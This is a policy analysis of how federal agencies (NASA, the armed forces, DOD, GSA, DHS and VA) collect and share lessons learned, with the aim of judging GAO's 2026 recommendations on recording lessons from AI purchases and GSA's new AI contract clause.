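GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports a survey of all 192 of the agency's programme and project managers, which drew 115 usable replies. Before the survey, 27% of respondents had not known about the lessons database. In the previous two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not. More than half said that they found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. Only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from the database, according to Nextgov (2001), which covered the survey's first results.

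That last figure is low, but it does not prove that the database wasted money. The database cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year to run, while the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, had cost $113 million to develop. One well-timed lesson could have paid for the database many times over. NASA could not say whether this had ever happened, because it counted how often people searched the database but not how often they applied what they found.

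The lander is also GAO's main example of a lesson that NASA failed to heed. NASA had learned from the failure of its 1992 Mars Observer mission that it was important for spacecraft to keep sending data about their condition during critical moments, but the lander's design prevented it from doing so during its descent. The data would not have saved the lander, whose engines probably shut down too early, but they would have made it easier to find out why it failed. Investigators attributed NASA's Mars failures partly to tight budgets and schedules, so it is possible that the designers knew the lesson but believed they lacked the money or time to apply it, and in that case a better database would not have helped.

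NASA broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations. It made the database easier to search and let people submit lessons in more formats. In April 2002, it also drafted a strategic plan for managing knowledge, but never finished it.

Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 NASA space and science projects launched since January 2005. Twelve of them had contributed lessons to the database. Sixteen had used it, but only six of those found it useful, and the other ten said it had not helped their projects. One manager had found nothing of use, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

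Managers complained that the entries were out of date, hard to search and irrelevant to their own projects. They were also short of time, and one described writing up lessons as essentially unfunded work on projects already struggling with their budgets and schedules. Teams break up quickly after a mission launches because other projects need the people.

A defender of GAO's remedy could reply that NASA's experience is a poor test of such rules because NASA did not enforce its own. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew about the rule on contributing lessons, and NASA had weakened it. Until 2007, managers had to submit lessons throughout a project. After that, they had to submit them only at the end, when the person who made the early decisions might have left.

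An agency could adopt the policy that GAO recommends, follow it faithfully, and still produce very few lessons. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that only two NASA centres, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Glenn Research Center, had fully carried out the agency's policy on lessons. Over three fiscal years, the laboratory contributed 35 lessons and Glenn contributed five. Funding does not explain the difference, because the laboratory received $70,000 for this work and Glenn received about $470,000, though some of Glenn's funding paid for activities across NASA.

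The inspector general doubted that NASA was wise to spend about $750,000 a year on the database. NASA's chief engineer agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and write a proper strategy, but defended the database as a worthwhile investment and one tool among several.

### The armed forces

The military also recorded lessons that went unread. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) described units that kept repeating mistakes even though every service had a lessons-learned programme. One major Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database, but in 1994 its units requested information from it only about once a week. Some units did not know that the Air Force had such databases. After Operation Restore Hope, the American intervention in Somalia, an Air Force report concluded that almost every problem in the operation had already been documented during earlier exercises and operations.

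The Army had more success in reducing friendly fire at its main combat training centre, the clearest improvement reported in any of these reviews. It analysed the centre's friendly-fire incidents from 1990 to 1993, looked for patterns, and drew up a plan to deal with them. After the plan took effect, incidents there fell by more than 50%. GAO had no comparison group, so other changes in training may have contributed, and the figure covers exercises rather than combat.

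Analysts studied the records and the Army acted on what they found, so this worked without soldiers having to search a database. The Center for Army Lessons Learned had a staff of about 25 for this kind of work. GAO's 2026 recommendations include nothing similar for AI.

An analyst of AI purchases would also have less evidence than the Army does. The Army's training centres put unit after unit through similar exercises, while observers and electronic instruments record what happens. A single agency may make only a handful of comparable AI purchases in a year, too few to show a pattern. This is a good argument for a government-wide repository, because someone at GSA could compare, say, 30 chatbot contracts from different agencies, though GSA would have to assign people to do it.

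### What happened to lessons about contracts

Two later reviews concern contracting, which makes them more relevant to AI purchases than spacecraft or combat exercises.

GAO's *DOD Utilities Privatization* (2020) examined how long DOD took to hand over electricity, water and gas systems on its bases to outside companies. In 2014 the office responsible for most of these contracts set milestones for the steps before an award. The average time from receiving the requirements to awarding the contract then fell from 61 months to 35.

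DOD had no archive of lessons when this happened. Its officials put what they had learned into revised guidance, templates and handbooks, which people preparing the next contract had to use anyway. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. If GAO based the comparison on the 21 contracts that DOD awarded in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, the figures would leave out any contract that began after the change and took five years or more.

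GAO still recommended an archive, reasoning that DOD had another 580 systems it could privatise. DOD agreed that it should have one. In September 2025 it said the archive would be in place by the end of September 2026, almost six and a half years after GAO's recommendation.

The Army moved faster after GAO's *Army Modernization* (2020) found that Army organisations had no consistent way to share lessons from other transaction agreements, the type of agreement DOD later used with leading AI companies. By June 2023 the Army Contracting Command had a website for these lessons and had assigned a division to review them every quarter. In October 2023 the Army confirmed that it had also created an archive for lessons from technology competitions and similar programmes. GAO closed four recommendations as implemented.

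GAO closed these recommendations because the websites, archives and procedures existed. For the October archive, the Army had told staff to start uploading and had shown GAO examples of the expected uploads. GAO does not report whether anyone negotiated a better agreement as a result. Two other recommendations, that the Army regularly analyse how it uses these agreements, were still open in August 2025. So the Army had set up the storage but had not finished the analysis, the part that had worked so well for friendly fire.

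GAO had used a similar standard for federal buildings. It closed its 2012 recommendation after the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for those buildings, adopted all eight steps in March 2013. GAO wrote that the process would help agencies learn lessons that could save lives, but it gave no evidence that any building had become safer. If GAO closes its four AI recommendations on the same basis, that will show that agencies are collecting lessons, but not whether the lessons improve what they buy.

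### Objections to a repository

Critics have good reason, from the experience of NASA and the Air Force, to say that busy officials do not read databases of lessons. The usual reply is that an agency should send lessons to people instead of waiting for them to search. When GAO looked for better models for NASA, it found that the Department of Energy emailed alerts about important lessons to its staff. At Ford, managers saw new practices every time they opened the company's database. They also had a strong reason to look for ideas, because every Ford plant had to raise its productivity by 5% a year.

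Federal buyers have no such target. GAO chose Ford because of its reputation for sharing knowledge, so the example cannot show that alerts and incentives would work in an ordinary organisation. An agency could require officials to list the repository entries they consulted before writing a solicitation, but some would search only to meet the requirement, as at least one NASA manager did.

A related objection is that every purchase is different. Officials from the US Marshals Service told GAO that lessons about security had limited value because each building has its own requirements, and several NASA managers thought their spacecraft were too unusual for anyone else's lessons to apply. Officials from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security disagreed, saying that attacks are so rare that many security officers may only ever learn about them from other people's experience. A contracting officer who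 buys one AI system every few years also has little experience to draw on. Lessons from an earlier purchase can help that officer if both purchases share the feature that caused the trouble, even if they differ in other ways.

The worry that lessons about AI go out of date is harder to answer. NASA left entries in its database indefinitely without checking whether they still applied, so managers had to search through a lot of irrelevant material. One official said reviewing the lessons for a project took about two weeks. A repository for AI would fill up with outdated entries much faster.

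GSA could deal with some of this by giving entries about models an expiry date and keeping those about contract terms for longer. Entries also need to appear quickly, because if validation takes six months, the model may already have been replaced. The Center for Army Lessons Learned advised GAO to tie the timetable to urgency, so that a warning goes out immediately and the careful analysis follows. Similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sometimes issues safety recommendations before finishing its final report.

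Lack of candour is another obstacle. NASA managers told GAO that they were reluctant to share negative lessons in case people thought they were bad at their jobs. One said that nobody is ever rewarded for explaining how they caused a problem. A police official in the 2012 review thought ego was the main barrier. The reviews mostly recommend management remedies, such as having senior leaders encourage openness, count information sharing in staff appraisals, and collect successes along with failures so that an entry does not look like an admission of fault.

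None of the reviews measured whether these remedies make people more honest. Requiring officials to write down lessons does not guarantee honesty, because they can comply with two bland sentences. Interviews may work better. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security interviewed witnesses for its videos, and GAO's auditors learned why VA had given up on SoKat by talking to the officials involved. GSA or an agency's acquisition office could briefly interview officials at the end of each AI contract. This would take them less time than writing a report, and the interviewer could ask for figures that a cautious author would leave out.

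Vendors may also object to agencies sharing information, particularly prices. A company that charges one agency twice as much as another would not want the two to compare prices. A company might also offer smaller discounts if it knew that every other agency would see them and ask for the same. But GSA already publishes its OneGov prices, and only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so a vendor's competitors would not see its entries.

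Confidential details are a more general problem, which the Army handled by removing them and sharing the rest. Officials from its lessons centre told GAO that excessive restrictions defeat the purpose of collecting lessons. For an AI contract, GSA might remove the vendor's technical secrets but keep the price, the accuracy and the reason for stopping, since the entry would be of little use without them.

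### Learning from colleagues

People also learn from each other without a repository. The NASA managers in GAO's survey said they learned lessons mainly from project reviews, briefings and informal discussions with colleagues. When GAO asked how NASA could improve, their first choice was mentoring.

GSA holds monthly meetings on AI as part of a community of practice. They cover topics such as federal guidance on buying AI and available commercial products, according to GAO. Meetings suit some lessons better than a database does, because an official may say things about a vendor that they would not put in writing, and a listener can ask whether the problem would arise in a different setting. But GAO does not report whether members discuss purchases that went badly, and the meetings had evidently not met officials' need for other buyers' lessons.

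Informal networks also have weaknesses that a repository could help with. They break up when people retire or change jobs, and they leave out anyone who does not know whom to ask. One official told GAO that informal information travels faster but is often anecdotal, so recipients have to be careful about its reliability. Informal networks and a repository would probably work best together, with repository entries that take only a few minutes to read and include the name of someone to call.

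Ten weeks after the AI report, GAO published *Cloud Computing* (2026), for which it interviewed officials at 24 agencies. Officials at 11 of them reported new technical difficulties with using several cloud vendors at once, such as getting the vendors' systems to work together. GAO concluded that agencies could learn from each other by sharing their leading practices, and made a recommendation on this to the Federal CIO Council, a body of agency technology chiefs. The council did not comment. GSA had accepted GAO's recommendation on AI lessons, but it disagreed with the one it received about managing cloud costs.

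GAO wanted to use federal contract data to total agencies' spending on cloud services, but found the data too imprecise and left the totals out of its review. Agencies have been buying cloud services since 2010, and if the government still cannot say what it spends on them, it will have difficulty showing that shared lessons have made AI cheaper.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA can also pass on a lesson by writing it into a contract clause that officials have to use. They can then apply the lesson without searching for it or even knowing about it. DOD's templates for utility contracts work in much the same way, and such a clause would give agencies the kind of standard language that VA officials asked for.

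GSA's autumn 2026 AI acquisition rules include such a clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA issued it as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking, after two rounds of public comment. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

An important part of the clause concerns government data. An AI company can learn a lot about an agency from how its staff use a product, even if no single prompt contains a secret. For example, one question about shipping routes reveals very little, but several thousand from the same office might reveal which company it is investigating. The clause addresses this by defining "government usage context". The definition closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who criticised the OneGov deals, had proposed at a listening session in July. The three questions in her test are whether the data relate to government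 use, whether they reveal how the government operates, and whether someone could work this out from many records even if no single record reveals it.

Tillipman welcomed the definition because it clarifies which information a company must protect, though she said a lot of work remained. The government has to protect its information without making the product worse or driving vendors away. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, also thought the final terms were a significant improvement on the drafts and a stronger basis for protecting government data.

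The most disputed part concerned ideology. GSA's earlier drafts included the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which stem from a July 2025 executive order. The final version drops the term from most of the clause and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks, and the government may still test language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

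Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what that phrase meant. She supports testing models for bias, but worried that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Anex-Ries also thought an official could still put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, said parts of the clause could still discourage them from selling to the government, and Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the comments to reduce duplicate compliance work and make the terms more workable for commercial products.

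This dispute shows that a contract clause does not necessarily reflect lessons from earlier contracts, since the terms on ideology came from a presidential order. The commenters Will names are companies, advocacy groups and a law professor. Their comments were evidently useful, since GSA changed the text, but they do not replace input from the officials who manage AI contracts.

A clause is also better at carrying some kinds of lesson than others. The purchases that GAO studied give an idea of the difference:

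| Experience | What a standard clause could do | What a repository entry could add |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA could not share its damage maps with states | Give agencies the right to share a model's outputs | What the right costs, and when an agency can do without it |
| NGA could not hold Maven's vendors to weekly deliveries | Require the contract to include performance measures | Which measures worked for imagery |
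| The Army received an offer that would have cost over $500 million a year | Require vendors to state the price for a whole fleet | How the Army worked out the cost and what it tried next |
| VA decided that SoKat was not worth the extra money | Let the agency test the product and stop early | The accuracy and price behind the decision |

A standard clause works best when nearly every buyer needs the same protection and is likely to forget to ask for it. The right to share outputs might be one such protection. But a clause cannot help an official judge whether a product is good or what price is reasonable, which are the questions that SoKat and the Army's licences raise.

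A badly written mandatory clause also affects every new contract that includes it, while perhaps only a few people follow bad advice in a repository entry. Vendors may raise their prices to cover the risk or decide not to bid. GSA therefore had a good reason to hold two rounds of comments, even though the process was slow. This is also a reason to keep mandatory terms few and general, and to leave the details to guidance that officials can ignore when it does not fit.

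The mandatory clause probably covers only part of the federal AI market, because it is a GSA rule and presumably applies to GSA's own contracts and to agencies that order through them. DOD, which dominates federal AI spending, often uses its own contracts or other transaction agreements, so its officials would have to learn about good terms another way.

GSA also needs lessons from buyers to improve the clause. Contracting officers have been using the current text since October, so they are in a position to know which terms vendors accepted without complaint, which raised the price, and which nobody has managed to enforce. GSA has not finished the formal rule and could ask them before it makes the text permanent.

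## What the four agencies promised and what they have done

All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendations, but only DHS and VA gave dates for carrying them out. The sixth premise, that changing agency policy would get lessons recorded and shared, depends on agencies changing their policies and officials following them.

### What GAO asked for

GAO addressed each recommendation to the head of an agency and named the senior official who should do the work. That official should change the agency's policies to set up a process and "require officials to systematically collect lessons learned" when they buy AI. The lessons should include best practices on contract clauses, and officials should submit them to GSA's repository so other agencies can apply them.

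An agency has to change its written policy, set up a process, require officials to collect lessons, and send the results to GSA. It could easily do only some of this. For example, a guide with a good template would give officials a process without requiring them to use it, and an agency that collected lessons but kept them on its own network would not help other agencies.

GAO let the agencies decide the details, including when officials should record a lesson. The timing matters in both of GAO's examples of failure. VA retired its suicide-risk tool, SoKat, before it entered production, so a rule that applied only to systems in production would have missed it. FEMA officials learned of their damage model's weaknesses during the contract, before FEMA extended it for 12 months. A rule that required them to record lessons only at the end of the contract would have been too late to inform that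 decision. A rule that applied whenever an agency extended or cancelled a purchase would have covered both cases.

### The four replies

GAO's draft was dated January 15, 2026. GSA replied on February 12, DHS on February 13 and DOD on March 13. GAO printed these letters and one from VA in its report.

| Agency | Promised change | Sharing with other agencies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOD | None described | None described | None |
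| DHS | New section in its AI procurement guide, and policy changes "as needed" | "As appropriate" | July 31, 2026 |
| GSA | "A plan", not described | None described | None |
| VA | Policies setting out what information officials must supply and when | Uploads to GSA's repository | August 1, 2026 |

VA's promise is the closest to GAO's recommendation. Its acquisition office said it would first work with others in the department to identify a process, then update VA's policies to specify what data officials must provide and the deadline for uploading it. VA did not explicitly say that collecting lessons would be compulsory, but the data requirements and deadlines imply it. The requirements could also prevent entries with too little detail to be useful, if VA asks for figures such as a product's price and accuracy.

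DHS gave an equally firm date for a less definite change. Its chief information officer's office would add a section on collecting lessons to an existing guide. Officials may be free to ignore a guide, and DHS promised to revise its policies only "as needed". Sharing "as appropriate" also leaves officials a lot of discretion. They have good reasons to withhold some information, such as how DHS detects intruders on its networks, but they could also decide that sharing an embarrassing purchase was inappropriate. DHS was a little more definite in its covering letter, which listed adding contract terms to the repository as an example of its commitments.

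GSA wrote only that it agreed with the recommendation and "has a plan to address it". DOD replied with a single sentence of agreement. GAO nevertheless reported that all four agencies had "identified plans" to address the recommendations. That describes the DHS and VA replies fairly and GSA's generously, but DOD's letter contains no plan. DOD officials may have told GAO more than they put in writing.

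DOD's reply was the least specific, but it matters most because DOD accounts for nearly all federal AI contract spending. DOD may also lack an obvious document to put the new rule in. In June 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that DOD had not issued department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and recommended that it do so. GAO had itself collected some lessons for DOD by asking 13 private companies how they buy AI. Some companies stressed considering intellectual property and data rights when negotiating a contract, which FEMA failed to do with its damage maps.

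None of the four agencies promised to go back and record lessons from purchases that had already ended. A new VA policy would not by itself produce a record of lessons from SoKat, and the people who remember why VA dropped it in January 2023 may have changed jobs. DHS had a better opportunity because it reported retiring both FEMA tools in the same month it replied to GAO, so it could have interviewed the teams while they still remembered the details.

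In mid-July 2026, GAO listed all four recommendations as open, but DHS and VA still had more than two weeks before their deadlines. Both deadlines had passed by early August, and it is not clear whether either agency met its deadline. An agency may also finish the work well before GAO confirms it.

### GSA's AI directive

GSA issued a new version of its internal AI directive on March 11, 2026, a month after it told GAO that it had a plan. In the directive, GSA (2026) wrote that agencies "must also contribute to interagency repositories of best practices and tools".

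This sentence is probably not an instruction to GSA's staff, though it looks like part of what GAO recommended. It is in the background section, in a list of what GSA believes laws and OMB documents direct all federal agencies to do. GSA's "must" is stricter than OMB's "should", but GSA did not say there which of its officials have to contribute, or what. The sentence also covers only sharing, and GAO's main complaint was that agencies had not collected anything to share.

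The sentence was already in the previous version of the directive, which GSA signed on November 4, 2025, ten weeks before the date on GAO's draft, so GSA did not add it in response to GAO. GSA revised the directive in March to align it with executive orders and OMB memos, according to its summary of changes.

The November version gives detailed duties to GSA's chief AI officer, a governance board, a safety team and the people who own, sponsor and use AI systems. Some come close to collecting lessons. The safety team must record its decisions about AI uses and the reasons for them, and system owners must report when they shut a system down. But the directive doesn't require anyone to record what GSA learned from buying a system, and it lists no duties for the chief acquisition officer, whom GAO wanted to change the policy. GSA's web page on the March version covers its purpose, background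 and scope but sets out no process for collecting lessons.

GSA may have put a requirement somewhere else. In July 2026 it was moving parts of its acquisition manual into a new handbook, which it told its acquisition staff to follow instead of the old text (GSA, 2026). The handbook would be a more natural place for the rule than a directive on information technology, because contracting officers already have to use it. GSA keeps the handbook's text on its internal site, so it could have added a rule without outsiders noticing. The directive is therefore only weak evidence that GSA has not acted.

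GSA already has a review it could build on. In its September 2025 compliance plan, GSA said that it re-evaluates every AI system in production once a year, including for cost efficiency. It could add a few questions to that review, such as which contract term the team would change if it bought the system again. GSA also reviews what went wrong after it shuts down a high-impact system for breaking the rules, but that review would not cover a tool like SoKat, which VA dropped because it was poor value.

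GSA's AI community of practice, which holds the monthly meetings, already has a "shared knowledge repository", but it is separate from the one OMB told GSA to build. Contractors who support government work can join the group if they have a government email address, so its repository is a poor place for frank comments about a vendor.

### How GAO decides that a recommendation is finished

GAO follows up by asking agencies what they have done, checking the evidence and updating a public page for each report. It may describe a recommendation as open, partially addressed or implemented. GAO can close a recommendation as implemented only if it concludes that the agency's actions meet the recommendation's "intent", so the agency does not have to follow the exact wording.

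GAO can close a recommendation even when the agency has not done exactly what it asked. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations to DOD. DOD agreed with all seven, and by August 2026 GAO had closed six. One of the six asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a DOD platform for developing AI. DOD later abandoned the platform, but GAO closed the recommendation because DOD had drawn up a roadmap and adopted other tools for the same purpose. Another asked for guidance that included performance indicators for AI. GAO closed it after DOD published a strategy and a process for developing such indicators.

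This flexibility is sensible, because making DOD plan for a platform it no longer wanted would have been pointless. But it also means GAO might accept a new section in DHS's guide as a change of policy, even if officials can disregard it.

DOD has been much slower to implement GAO's priority recommendations, the ones GAO considers most important. GAO wrote to DOD in 2024 that the department had implemented 19 of 89 open priority recommendations since June 2023, or about a fifth. GAO had made those 19 between 2011 and 2021, so some had been open for more than a decade. DOD will probably do better on the AI recommendations, because many priority recommendations involve large and difficult reforms, while requiring officials to write down lessons is a small change. Its record of implementing six out of seven recommendations in about four years may be a better guide. Even at that pace, much of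 what officials know about today's AI products would be out of date before DOD required them to write it down.

### VA's policy on buying in bulk

VA has had to turn OMB purchasing guidance into its own policy before. That guidance covered category management, an OMB-led effort to have agencies buy common goods and services, such as computers and medical supplies, as if they were one large customer. VA adopted a policy and in 2020 assigned officials to manage 10 categories of spending.

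VA met its annual category management goals from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, and in fiscal year 2024 it managed 91.7% of its contract obligations using this approach. But GAO's *VA Acquisitions* (2025) found that the officials in charge did not have to take the relevant training and that VA had no way to hold them accountable for doing the job well. Some had not been trained, and they did not set savings goals for their categories. GAO later wrote that VA had missed opportunities to save billions of dollars.

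In its April 2026 report, GAO cited VA's case to show that OMB's purchasing reforms depend on what agencies do with them. The case also counts against relying on a policy alone. VA had a policy and named officials in charge of it, but it still fell short on training and savings goals, and nobody was making those officials address them. The same could happen with lessons about AI. If VA only counts how many entries its staff upload, it could collect many that are of no use to other buyers. Someone would also have to read a sample of the entries and send back those without a price or a reason for stopping.

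Other problems in VA's acquisition office could hinder its new policy. VA's acquisition management has been on GAO's High Risk List of government activities with serious weaknesses since 2019. GAO's reasons included inconsistent leadership and a lack of strategic planning, although it has since noted meaningful progress. VA is also reorganising, which could delay the policy if responsibility for it moves to different people.

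### DOD's work on responsible AI

DOD has had similar trouble carrying out its plans for Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. DOD's main plan dates from 2022 and also assigned the "Acquisition Toolkit" that was still unfinished in September 2025. Of the plan's 64 tasks, 29 were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings.

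DOD had too few people for the work. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office responsible had filled three of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the work, had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when DOD moved it under its research and engineering chief.

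DOD also had a council where its components, such as the military services, were supposed to work together on responsible AI, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, officials from four components ran into problems they said "would have benefited from collaboration", as Bot Mutiny quotes from GAO's report. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty getting practices from other components while setting up its own oversight system.

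DOD had a council for sharing lessons, but it stopped meeting when staff were busy with other things, which suggests that lack of time was at least part of why lessons weren't shared. The council also had no charter saying how often it should meet or who was responsible for what, and GAO warned that it could lapse again without one. A written requirement might have made it harder for officials to stop meeting.

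In October GAO recommended that DOD give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs. Its April recommendations on lessons covered only the written requirement. If DOD now requires staff to collect lessons but doesn't give anyone time to do it, this could become another unfinished task. In January 2026 DOD issued a strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force, and officials under pressure to move fast may see writing up a purchase as a delay.

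In one encouraging detail from the October report, officials told GAO that a branch of the AI office plans to gather lessons from responsible AI tools and best practices and share them across DOD. Some of these would probably be useful to buyers. An Air Force respondent told GAO that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, a problem another component could try to fix in its next contract.

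But GAO recommended in April that the under secretary for acquisition update DOD's policies, and the AI office now reports to a different under secretary. The two under secretaries will have to agree on who collects what. DOD has struggled with this kind of question before. Under the one recommendation still open from 2022, it is supposed to define who does what when its components work together on AI. DOD had planned to do this in a directive after issuing the AI office's charter. It issued the charter in November 2024 but had not published the directive by August 2025, when it reorganised the office and ordered an update to the charter.

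The dates that DHS and VA gave are better than none, but they are not strong evidence that the work will be done on time. DOD also gave GAO target dates after GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO made three recommendations, and in August 2024 DOD sent it a plan with target dates of September 2026 and March 2027, but said it would need more money to carry out part of the plan. As of September 2025, DOD had given GAO no further information, and in August 2026 GAO still listed two of the recommendations as open and the third as partially addressed.

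### What Congress can do

In its October report, GAO recommended that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which appear to include the open ones from 2022 and 2023. GAO has not asked Congress to do the same for the April 2026 recommendations on lessons from buying AI, which were six months old when the October report came out.

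Members of Congress can press an agency through hearings, legislation, budget decisions and spending restrictions, according to the website Legis1. Hearings would be the easiest to use here. Senators Peters and Tillis, who requested the April report, could ask DOD for a date and GSA for a description of its plan. Restricting funds could delay useful AI systems because of missing paperwork.

Legislation would take longer, but it could require agencies to contribute to the repository, something OMB probably only recommended. It could also specify whether that requirement covers national security systems such as Maven, which the OMB memo exempts. Without such a law, DOD can decide how much of its experience with those systems to share.
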